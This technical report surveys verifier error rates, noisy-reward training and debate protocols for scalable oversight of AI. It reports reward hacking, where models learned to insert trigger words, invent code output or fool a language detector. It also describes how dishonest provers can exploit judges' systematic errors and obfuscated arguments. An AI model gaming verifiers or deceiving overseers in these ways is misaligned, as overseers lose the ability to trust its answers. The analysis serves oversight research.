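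They name several other difficulties. To set the payoffs for auditing training data, a designer has to estimate how much harm each corrupted example causes, even when annotators collude and the data change over time. In evaluation, the payoffs should reflect rare disasters more than average error, and there are few records of real attacks to show how attackers behave. In deployment, the system has to choose models in real time while still learning how risky each one is.

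Their last difficulty is the most serious for a prover-verifier game. An airport has a fixed list of terminals, but AI systems face an open-ended range of tasks, and their failures can be subtle, delayed or caused by several models interacting. In a checking game, each incorrect proof is a target, and a capable prover can find targets the designer never thought to list. A verifier still covers those proofs to some extent because it scores whatever the prover submits, but the designer cannot calculate the best commitment without knowing which proofs the verifier would accept.

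## What error rates imply about an accepted answer

The operator of a deployed verifier sees its verdicts but not the true labels, and wants to know how likely an accepted answer is to be correct. That probability depends on both the verifier's error rates and how often the prover's answers are correct overall.

### The base rate

Suppose a prover answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 right. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones, so it accepts 180 correct answers and 80 incorrect ones. Only 180 of the 260 accepted answers, or 69%, are correct, although the verifier judges nine answers in ten correctly.

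This share is the verifier's precision. Let A be the prover's accuracy. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{precision}=\frac{A\cdot \text{TPR}}{A\cdot \text{TPR}+(1-A)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

With the same verifier, precision is 90% when the prover's accuracy is 0.5, 32% when it is 0.05 and 8% when it is 0.01. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 9 here. A precision of 99% at an accuracy of 0.2 would require a ratio of 396, so with the same TPR, the verifier could accept at most 0.23% of incorrect answers.

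A verifier's TPR and FPR describe its performance on one prover's answers and can change with a different prover. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning. One verifier, which had no answer key, had an FPR of 32% on a weak model's answers and 83% on a strong model's. If its TPR is 0.9 in both cases and the provers' accuracies are 0.2 and 0.6, acceptance raises the probability that an answer is correct from 20% to 41% for the weak prover, but only from 60% to 62% for the strong one (derived here).

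Because e_s caps the share of problems on which any prover can get an incorrect answer accepted in a single attempt, it also limits the errors among accepted answers (derived here):

$$\Pr[\text{incorrect}\mid\text{accepted}]\;\le\;\frac{e_s}{\text{share of answers accepted}}$$

The operator can measure the bound's denominator, the share of answers the verifier accepts, without any labels. With e_s = 0.10 and 26% of answers accepted, at least 61.5% of the accepted answers are correct. If the verifier accepts only 10% of answers, the bound guarantees nothing, because every accepted answer could be wrong.

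### Resampling until the verifier accepts

If the verifier rejects an answer, the operator can ask the prover for another one and continue until the verifier accepts. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show that for a fixed question, the accuracy of this procedure equals the verifier's precision. Each try produces a correct accepted answer with probability 0.18 and an incorrect one with probability 0.08, so an accepted answer is correct with probability 0.18/0.26, or 69%, however many tries it takes. Retries raise the chance of getting an accepted answer from 26% after one try to 95% after ten.

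Across different questions, resampling can lower the precision (derived here). Suppose the prover has accuracy 0.4 on half of the questions and 0 on the other half, which again averages 0.2. With one try per question, 69% of accepted answers are correct, as before. If the operator resamples until acceptance, every question ends with an accepted answer. On the easier half, 86% of these are correct, but on the harder half none are, so the overall precision falls to 43%. Precision is higher with one try because most answers to the harder questions are rejected, whereas resampling continues until a wrong answer to each of them is accepted.

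An adversary that submits only fakes gains even more from retries. As in the earlier example with 100 randomly drawn verifiers, a 1% chance that a fake passes on each try becomes about a 63% chance that at least one passes in 100 independent tries. To keep that overall chance below 1%, the verifier would have to accept each fake with a probability of at most about 0.01%. If the 1% instead means that the verifier accepts every fake on one problem in a hundred and none on the others, retrying the same problem does not help the adversary.

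Errors can also build up within a single proof when a verifier checks it step by step. If each accepted step is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a 50-step proof is entirely correct only 61% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* is motivated by this kind of amplification, in which seemingly benign errors in a learned verifier make standard generation methods fail badly.

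### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Many verifiers output a score, and the operator can raise precision by accepting only very high scores. How far this goes depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the acceptance threshold changes. Dorner and colleagues prove that as the threshold becomes stricter, precision approaches

$$\frac{s\,A}{s\,A+(1-A)}$$

where s is the slope of the curve at the origin. At an accuracy of 0.2, a slope of 9 gives a ceiling of 69% and a slope of 36 gives 90%. The ceiling is 100% only if some correct answers score above practically all incorrect ones.

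Best-of-n selection approaches the same ceiling as n grows. For the verifier in the first example, which only accepts or rejects, best-of-10 is right 66% of the time if it breaks ties at random (derived here). With a perfect verifier it would be right 89% of the time, which is the probability that at least one of the ten answers is correct.

Accuracy at small n is a poor guide to accuracy at large n. For any accuracy curve up to a given n that levels off below 100%, Dorner and colleagues construct two verifiers that almost match it. As n grows further, the accuracy of one falls to zero and that of the other rises to 100%. Small samples rarely contain the answers with the most extreme scores, but those answers determine accuracy at large n. In an experiment on one grade-school math question, several verifiers performed almost identically up to n = 3 and then diverged.

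*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds the generator's coverage to this analysis and shows how coverage and the ROC curve together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible policy.

### Repeating the check on one answer

Checking the same answer many times is different from asking for new answers, and it can raise precision. Suppose a verifier accepts any correct claim with probability 0.7 and any incorrect one with probability 0.4, using fresh randomness each time. An overseer could run it 200 times and accept the claim if at least 55% of the runs accept.

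1. For a correct claim, the expected share of acceptances is 0.7, so a wrong final verdict requires the observed share to fall short by more than 0.15.
2. For an incorrect claim, the expected share is 0.4, and a wrong verdict requires the observed share to exceed it by at least 0.15.
3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of k independent verdicts misses its expectation by t or more in a given direction with probability at most e^(−2kt²). With k = 200 and t = 0.15, that is e^(−9), or about 0.0001.

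When accuracy is 0.2, precision is 30% after one check and more than 99.9% after 200. With any fixed gap g between the two acceptance rates, repeated checks can bring both error rates down to any target η. This takes at most 2 ln(1/η)/g² checks, so a gap one tenth as large raises that bound by a factor of 100.

Interactive proofs rely on this kind of amplification. *Trust but Verify* describes a version in which a false claim passes each successive round with probability at most q, and so passes all T rounds with probability at most q^T. At q = 1/2, the bound after twenty rounds is about one in a million. Rejecting a claim after a single failed round works only if true claims almost never fail one. In the example above, a correct claim would pass 20 checks in a row less than 0.1% of the time, which is why the rule uses a threshold.

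Repetition reduces error in classical proof systems because the gap between the acceptance probabilities for true and false claims holds for every individual claim, whatever the prover does, and because the verifier draws new random bits in each round. A learned verifier may lack both properties. If it is deterministic, an acceptance rate of 0.4 on incorrect proofs means that it always accepts 40% of them and always rejects the rest. Running it 200 times on the same proof then returns the same verdict every time.

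Most learned verifiers probably make both random and repeatable mistakes. Consider a verifier with the same average rates, 0.7 and 0.4, but the following behaviour (derived here):

- It always rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts each of the others with probability 7/9.
- It always accepts 10% of incorrect answers and accepts each of the others with probability 1/3.

Running 200 checks with the 55% threshold removes almost all the random mistakes but leaves the repeatable ones. The verifier then accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, which raises its precision from 30% to 69% at an accuracy of 0.2. More checks would not raise it further. Repetition can even make some mistakes more likely, since a fake that passes a single check with probability 0.6 is very likely to pass this vote. Two indistinguishable proofs get the same distribution of votes however often the verifier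 checks them, so the bound e_c + e_s ≥ h still applies.

Some errors of current models seem to be random. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) finds that repeated evaluation improves a language model's verdicts and the best-of-n selection based on them. Finer scores and separate criteria also improve both.

### What partly independent verifiers recover

Using several different verifiers can remove mistakes that one verifier would repeat, but only if they do not share them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much independence a panel has. If the errors of k judges have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

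$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

This is the number of independent judges whose average vote would vary as much as the panel's. As k grows, it approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it.

Kohli asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise that to only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% predicted for independent votes. Across all items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best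 member 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that predicted for independent votes, even with access to the correct answers. Some of the shared "errors" may reflect real ambiguity, because one third of the items were drawn from those on which people disagreed most.

A small correlation between checks undoes the guarantee from 200 checks. At φ = 0.05, the average of 200 votes has the same variance as the average of about 18 independent votes. Hoeffding's inequality still can't be applied with 18 in place of 200, because only the variance is equivalent. Using that variance, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the panel's error is at most 34% on correct claims and 37% on incorrect ones (derived here).

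A partly independent second verifier is still worth having. Suppose two verifiers each accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, and the operator requires both to accept. The table shows the result when 20% of answers are correct, assuming the verifiers' verdicts are equally correlated on correct and incorrect answers (derived here).

| Correlation of errors | Both accept a correct answer | Both accept an incorrect answer | Precision |
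|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 1.0% | 95% |
| 0.39 | 85% | 4.5% | 82% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 69% |

At the correlation Kohli measured, the second verifier adds about half as much precision as an independent one would. This estimate assumes that the prover ignores the verifiers. A prover that searches for fakes both verifiers accept can succeed much more than 4.5% of the time, and a correlation measured on ordinary answers does not bound its success rate.

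### Precision from measured completeness and soundness

The theorem given earlier from *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* also bounds precision, but of the evidence rather than the answer. Merlin, the helpful prover, selects a feature from a random input, and precision is the probability that another random input containing this feature belongs to the same class as the first.

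A tester can measure the bound's error rates, ε_c and ε_s, on test data and can easily estimate the class imbalance B. Morgana's relative strength α and the asymmetric feature correlation κ are harder to determine. The theorem also assumes exactly two classes and that every input belongs to one of them.

An example from the paper shows why the bound needs κ. One class consists of n images with a single fish each and one image with n fruits. The other consists of n images with a single fruit each and one image with n fish. Each individual fish or fruit appears once in each class, so it gives no information about the class, and precision is 50%. But Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only on the image with n fruits and the image with n fish, and Morgana can fool the verifier only on those two.

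With n = 99, both error rates are 1%. Assuming κ = 1 would give a guaranteed precision of 98%, but κ is actually 99, so the valid bound is 49%. Low measured error rates therefore guarantee little about the evidence unless κ is small, which the researchers cannot confirm for complex datasets. They prove that κ is at most the largest number of features in any input, but this number is enormous if a feature can be any subset of an image's pixels. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, they assumed moderate values of κ and 1/α, and the bound was always below the measured precision. It was close for large features and loose for small ones.

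### Training on a noisy verifier's verdicts

Developers also use verifiers' verdicts as rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the prover writes a group of answers to each problem, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) study when this works despite verifier errors.

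They assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. A correct answer then has an expected reward of TPR and an incorrect one of FPR, and the difference is

$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

Let w be the probability that the prover's answer is wrong, η the learning rate and σ(w) the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, training changes w at the rate

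$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

If J is positive, w falls towards zero, if J is negative, it rises towards one, and if J is zero, it does not change systematically. J is positive exactly when acceptance makes an answer more likely to be correct (derived here), but precision can still be low. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.6 has J = 0.3, so training should help, although at an accuracy of 0.2 only 27% of the accepted answers are correct.

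Rad and colleagues tested the model by training a small language model on Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts. Before training, the language model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | FPR | False-negative rate (1 − TPR) | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
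| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of change. At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite their result on late training in support, but that result predicts faster convergence when there are no false negatives, which implies the opposite. The equation explains the difference early in training (derived here). At w = 0.872, J/σ(w) is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because accepting most wrong answers makes the rewards noisier.

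Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its outcome. This holds in their model when there is no KL penalty, the usual limit on how far the prover may move from its starting point. With the penalty, accuracy settles below 100% at a level that depends on J, so noise does affect the outcome. Their experiment made only two passes through the data, and they do not claim to have observed the final accuracy.

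Two results in Gupta and Joshi's survey do not fit the rule. When experimenters flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, one Llama model collapsed, even though J averaged 0.4. A Qwen model lost only about four points when 40% were flipped. Another Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a math benchmark from random rewards, where J is zero, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Researchers still disagree about whether this gain came from the training algorithm, from test questions in the training data, or from something else.

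A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them by replacing each reward r with (r − FPR)/J, whose expected value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. At J = 0.1, this multiplies the noise by ten. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

### When errors depend on what the prover writes

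The J rule assumes that what the prover writes affects errors only through whether it is correct. The formulas for precision, best-of-n selection and effective votes allow errors to depend on the answer, but they take the prover's answers as fixed. None of them covers a prover that changes its answers to exploit the verifier. The bound that uses e_s does cover such a prover, as does amplification in interactive proofs, whose gap holds for every claim and every prover strategy. The Merlin-Arthur bound allows the provers to adapt, as long as the adversary remains strong enough relative to Merlin.

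The same error rates can lead to very different training outcomes, depending on where the errors come from (derived here). With a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.1 and an initial accuracy of 0.2, the model of Rad and colleagues predicts that accuracy will approach 100% if the verifier's errors are random and independent each time it judges an answer, because training averages them out. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the verifier instead always gives the same answer the same verdict, the optimal policy approaches the prover's original distribution restricted to accepted answers as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. At the same rates and initial accuracy, that limiting policy is right only 69% of the time. It already receives the maximum reward, so becoming more accurate would not increase its reward.

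In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested such repeatable errors on arithmetic problems. In one experiment the verifier accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", and in another every answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, the trained model solved 85.6% of the problems with a correct verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The model trained with the "Certainly" error added the word to mostly sound reasoning, while the one trained with the "python" error learned to write code and invent the output.

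The effect of rewarding a trigger phrase depends on how common the phrase is and how accurate the answers containing it are. Before training, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a given phrase were more or less accurate than average. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if those answers were less accurate and to a plateau if they were more accurate. Rare phrases found in less accurate answers usually disappeared during training.

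A lower initial error rate did not guarantee a better outcome. When one verifier accepted wrong answers close to the true value on either side, accuracy levelled off. Accepting them on only one side lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the results worse, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. J also changes during such training. Once every answer contains the trigger, the verifier accepts everything and J is zero, however high it started.

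Repeatable false negatives did much less harm. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Using a correct verifier on one training step in ten was enough to overcome the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

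## Debate and interactive proofs with a judge who makes mistakes

A verifier that cannot reliably judge a long proof may still be able to judge a single line of it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two capable AI systems argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge, who takes the verifier's role. They narrow their disagreement until the judge only has to settle one small question. Interaction can therefore replace a better verifier when proofs are too long to check, but it helps much less when the judge gets the small questions wrong in the same way every time.

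### Narrowing an argument to one step

Suppose a prover defends an answer with a computation of a million steps, and a challenger disputes it. The prover states the result at the halfway point, and the challenger chooses the half that contains the error. They repeat this on the chosen half until, after 20 rounds, a single step is left for the judge to check. Alternatively, the prover writes out the whole argument and the challenger points to one step.

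In the second version, a correct argument survives every challenger only if the judge accepts all its steps, but the judge can overlook some faulty steps in an incorrect argument (derived here). This assumes that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same step. A dishonest challenger will point to any step of a correct argument that the judge wrongly rejects. An incorrect argument fails if the judge rejects at least one of its steps and the challenger can find that step.

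Interaction cannot help at all if the judge's answers don't depend on whether the claim is true. Suppose the judge would answer every question the debaters could ask in the same way whether the claim is true or false. Let e_c be the probability that an honest prover loses when the claim is true, and e_s the probability that a dishonest prover beats an honest challenger when it is false. Then e_c + e_s ≥ 1 (derived here):

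1. If the claim is true, the honest prover's strategy wins with probability at least 1 − e_c against any challenger.
2. If the claim is false, a dishonest prover can copy that strategy. The judge reacts identically, so the strategy still wins with probability at least 1 − e_c, even against an honest challenger.
3. So e_s is at least 1 − e_c.

This extends the earlier bound for twinned problems to debates of any length.

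### Doubly-efficient debate

The best-known theorems about interactive proofs apply to tasks with a precise mathematical definition. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that they fail once a task includes calls to a black box such as human judgment. Competition between two provers restores efficient checking. In the paper's model, the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and the judge does far less work than either.

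The task is a set of instructions, some of which require human judgment. For example, the instructions might be to review the studies on caffeine and learning but leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. The correct answer is defined as the one the instructions would produce if people made every such judgment. If people always overlook a certain flaw, "no flaw" counts as correct. The theorems therefore guarantee that a short debate will agree with an exhaustive human review, even if that review would be wrong.

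When human judgments are deterministic, the honest debater always wins. To allow for disagreement between people, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model each judgment as a random draw, in which a given question gets the answer "yes" with a fixed probability, independently each time. The debate then runs as follows:

1. At each step, the prover states the probability of a "yes", for instance that three quarters of raters would call a study flawed.
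2. Each debater supplies a random number. The two numbers together determine the outcome of the draw, so neither debater controls it.
3. The challenger can stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability. The judge then answers that question many times, and the prover wins only if the observed share is close enough to the stated one.
4. If the challenger never objects, the final result of the computation stands.

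Small errors in the stated probabilities can add up over many steps. The theorem therefore assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that shifting every answer probability by at most γ shifts the probability of a final "yes" by less than Kγ. Under this assumption, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, whether it argues for "yes" or "no", and repeating the debate raises that probability. The number of judgments needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument.

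That number can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million independent judgments of the disputed question, enough to check the stated probability to within 1/600 (derived here). Constants in such proofs are rarely tight, and the version the researchers formalized in Lean uses different ones. A larger K requires even more judgments. K can be as large as the number of steps, and the savings disappear once K² reaches the number of steps.

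The protocol also requires debaters that can predict human judgments accurately and write out the full argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work if the judge answers some questions incorrectly.

### Prover-estimator debate

In recursive debate, the prover splits a claim into subclaims and then splits only the disputed subclaim further, so the full argument never has to be written out. This creates the problem of obfuscated arguments, which the AI researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020. For example, a dishonest prover can claim that a large number is prime on the grounds that none of 100 ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can use efficient tests to learn that the number is not prime, but neither can find a factor, so the challenger doesn't know which range to dispute.

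*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* replaces the challenger with an estimator, which gives probabilities for the subclaims and does not have to locate the error. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability p̂ for the current claim is too low (a = 1), too high (a = −1) or about right (a = 0), and splits the claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
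3. A trusted random draw picks one combination z, and an agreed rule M computes whether the claim would then be true (1) or false (0).
4. The prover receives the reward below, which the estimator loses, and chooses a subclaim for the next round.

$$\text{reward}_k=\rho^{-k}\,a\,\big(M(z)-\hat p\big)$$

Here k counts down from d to 0, and ρ measures stability, as explained below. In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces M(z).

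In the prime-number example, the estimator can spread its probability evenly over the 100 combinations with exactly one false subclaim. It then rates the main claim as false and each subclaim as 99% likely, without contradiction. If the prover picks a subclaim blindly and says that 99% is too low, its expected gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0 (derived here), so the prover can profit only if it knows which subclaim is false.

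The estimator could also use its uncertainty to undermine honest arguments by lowering every probability slightly. The protocol therefore protects only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable at a claim if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem false. The three researchers who found and fixed the error became coauthors, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

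The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds do, flipping the majority means overturning a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of those in favour, so ρ = 4. For many studies, with a share s in favour, ρ = s/(s − ½) (derived for this report). The reward difference between honest and dishonest provers shrinks as 1/ρ^d, so training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal.

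| Studies in favour | ρ | ρ³ (three levels of subclaims) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 11 |
| 67% | 4 | 64 |
| 55% | 11 | 1,331 |
| 51% | 51 | 132,651 |

The main result concerns approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which the prover leads. Here R = ρ^(d+1), and α is the equilibrium's tolerance.

1. An honest prover earns at least (1 − 2ε)/R on average, whatever the estimator does.
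2. If a prover answers a share w of questions wrongly, some estimator holds its average reward to (1 − w)/R + η, where η shrinks as the estimator gets more computation. An estimator within α of its best response holds it to that plus α.
3. At equilibrium, the prover earns at most α less than the honest strategy would. So w ≤ 2ε + (η + 2α)R, which is below 5ε if η = ε/R and α < ε/R.

The prover therefore answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, which is 90% for ε = 0.02, but the conditions are strict. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, R is 4,096, so both players must be within about 0.000005 of their best payoffs. The prover must also know the answers to all the subclaims and have a stable argument, and each of these two conditions can fail on at most about five questions in a million (derived here).

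The theorem proves that a good estimator exists but doesn't show how to train one. The proof constructs the estimator by gradient descent towards the true answers, which nobody has during training. The bound on the estimator's size also grows with 2^(3q), which is about 10⁸⁹ for a claim that rests on 99 studies (derived here).

### Barnes's objection

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) write in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, an honest prover may lose, but the protocol still discourages dishonesty. Barnes praised the technical work in a comment but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. She argued that it was always possible to get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is telling obfuscated arguments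 from honest ones that are also long and fragile. She wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post.

She added that stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Under the corrected definition, a claim that two halves of a proof are both correct has ρ = 2 (derived here). Splitting a proof of 1,024 steps in half ten times therefore gives ρ^d = 1,024, so debate saves nothing over checking every step.

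Irving agreed with Barnes's main point and said his team hoped to run more experiments with people and to build datasets that test for obfuscation. The summary does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments, so the disagreement is mainly about how much weight to give the result. Barnes's narrower reading fits the theorem better, because the theorem rules out dishonest equilibria only where the honest prover has a stable argument.

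Later work confirms that the limit applies beyond this protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) brings back the challenger. The challenger can either show that the prover's argument is too unstable, which makes the prover lose at once, or choose a random subclaim for the next round. If the prover falsely claims that two thirds of the studies support the drug, at least a quarter of the studies it lists as favourable are not, so the challenger picks one of those with probability at least 1/4. Over d levels, the challenger catches a lie with probability at least ρ^(−d).

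Honesty is then the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question. In the July 2026 correction, only average guarantees were thought possible. But Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d queries, so fragile arguments still take many queries to check under any such protocol.

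### An attempt to train models on the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The prover and the estimator both started from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In place of a human judge, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 checked the final subclaims several times and took a majority vote. In each of up to 100 rounds, the estimator learned to minimize its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth. The prover learned by reinforcement learning every fifth round.

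Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it had the passage in front of it. Guan and Hou trace the failure to four assumptions of the theory:

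| Assumption | What they looked at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated estimator | Brier score | Large swings, no consistent improvement |
| Stable arguments | Coherence of subclaims | Subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| Best responses | Prover's reward and change in behaviour | Reward near or below zero, almost no change |
| Reliable judge | Agreement between repeated checks | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness |

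Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the game's incentives do not translate into strategies that models can learn, and that the cause is structural rather than a lack of scale. The prover learned only every fifth round, so it got 20 updates in 100 rounds, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat. It had barely begun to learn, so the experiment could not show which equilibrium a trained prover would reach. The abstract describes models that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with how little the prover changed.

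Guan and Hou acknowledge that their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they never tested deliberate obfuscation. The experiment does show that models of this size, with this amount of training, don't meet the theorem's conditions.

### One prover instead of two

Debate relies on strong assumptions about the debaters. When a reader of the forum summary asked what happens if only the prover knows where a flaw is, Irving replied that the results need the estimator to know what the prover knows. A stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot answer.

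*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater, so it no longer has to assume that two models are equally capable, that training gives them the right incentives to oppose each other, or that one of them is truthful. Its proofs need a different assumption, because an earlier impossibility result rules out efficient single-prover proofs for all tasks that involve a black box. For example, if a conclusion depends on all of a million judgments being right, the verifier has to check every one.

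Their main assumption is that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same if at most a share ε of the judgments change. One of their protocols then works as follows:

1. The prover lists every question in the computation with the judge's supposed answer, and commits to the list by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that these answers lead to the claimed output.
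3. The verifier picks 2/ε questions at random, and the prover reveals its answers to them.
4. The judge answers the same questions, and the verifier rejects if any answer differs.

If more than a share ε of the listed answers are false, the sample misses all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. With ε = 0.05, the judge answers 40 questions, regardless of how many judgments the computation contains. Three independent samples reduce the chance of missing every false answer to about 0.25%. This protocol is secure only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give slower protocols that are secure against provers with unlimited computing power.

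Robustness is closely related to stability. Li and colleagues note that ε-robustness implies a ρ of order 1/ε. When two thirds of studies favour a drug, the majority holds despite errors in almost a sixth of them, so the bound on ρ is about 6. The actual ρ is 4, because the challenger in their debate only examines studies that the prover lists as favourable. Both methods work poorly for a proof that fails if any step is wrong.

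Chen and colleagues also handle computations that are not robust, provided a low-degree polynomial describes the black box. The verifier then needs only one query. The method suits databases better than people, because the query may be a point in an abstract number system that doesn't correspond to any question a person could answer.

A third option is for the judge to sign each answer cryptographically. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that signatures allow efficient checking without an honest opponent or a robust computation. But the judge must then answer every question the prover uses, so signatures save the verifier's time, not the judge's (derived here). Signed answers can also be wrong, since a signature proves only that the judge gave the answer.

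None of these single-prover methods applies to tasks that people can't describe, because the verifier must know what computation the prover should carry out. Chen and colleagues leave such tasks as an open problem, and they leave experiments to future work.

### Random and systematic errors

Judges can make random errors, which vary each time they answer a question, or systematic ones, which recur. A protocol can average out random errors, but even these must be rare when debates seldom reach the flaw. Suppose the judge in the protocol of Li and colleagues errs independently with probability β on each final question. An honest prover then loses a debate with probability at most β, and a dishonest one loses with probability at least (1 − β)/ρ^d. Repeating the debate can reliably tell the two provers apart only if β is below 1/(ρ^d + 1), which is about 0.1% for ρ = 4 and d = 5 (derived here).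 If each rater errs 10% of the time, a majority of 15 independent raters errs only about 0.003% of the time, well below that limit.

Systematic errors are much more damaging than random ones, because a debater can look for them. Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 steps and a challenger may dispute any one of them. If the judge has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting the disputed step in each debate, the challenger wins 0.1% of debates. If the judge instead always rejects the same 0.1% of steps, scattered at random across arguments, about 63% of correct arguments contain at least one such step, and a challenger that finds it wins every time (derived here). Adding raters doesn't help if they make the same errors.

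The Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate covers only small systematic errors. If K = 10 and every answer probability is off by at most 0.01, the final probability shifts by less than 0.1. But the condition uses the largest deviation on any question, so the bound guarantees nothing if the judge is completely wrong about even one (derived here).

In the forum discussion of prover-estimator debate, Charlie Steiner gave an example of how a debater could exploit such errors. He imagined people who rate any claim with negative sentiment as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it can word them to make the judge's probabilities inconsistent. The estimator then loses whether it matches the judge or stays consistent. Irving replied that biased judges can make even the full computation unsafe, before any protocol shortens it. He worried especially about using AI to automate safety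 research, because people like to believe that new safety methods will work.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without knowing which ones. An added rule lets the challenger select up to a fraction ε of all possible questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers it chooses. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win only with an argument that holds under every such set of replacements.

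The rule can be too strict. If there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, the challenger may rewrite 100 answers. It can then defeat any argument that rests on 30 questions by rewriting all 30 answers (derived here). A reader made a similar objection to Irving's post.

The share ε also depends on which questions one counts. A judge may be wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters may steer almost every debate to those questions. If debaters make no question more than 20 times as common as usual, an error rate of 1% can grow to at most 20%, by the same reasoning as for best-of-n selection (derived here). Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they also need to know how often the judge answers them correctly. Irving suggests estimating this by giving larger teams of experts more time on a sample of questions, although even careful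 experts can share a bias.

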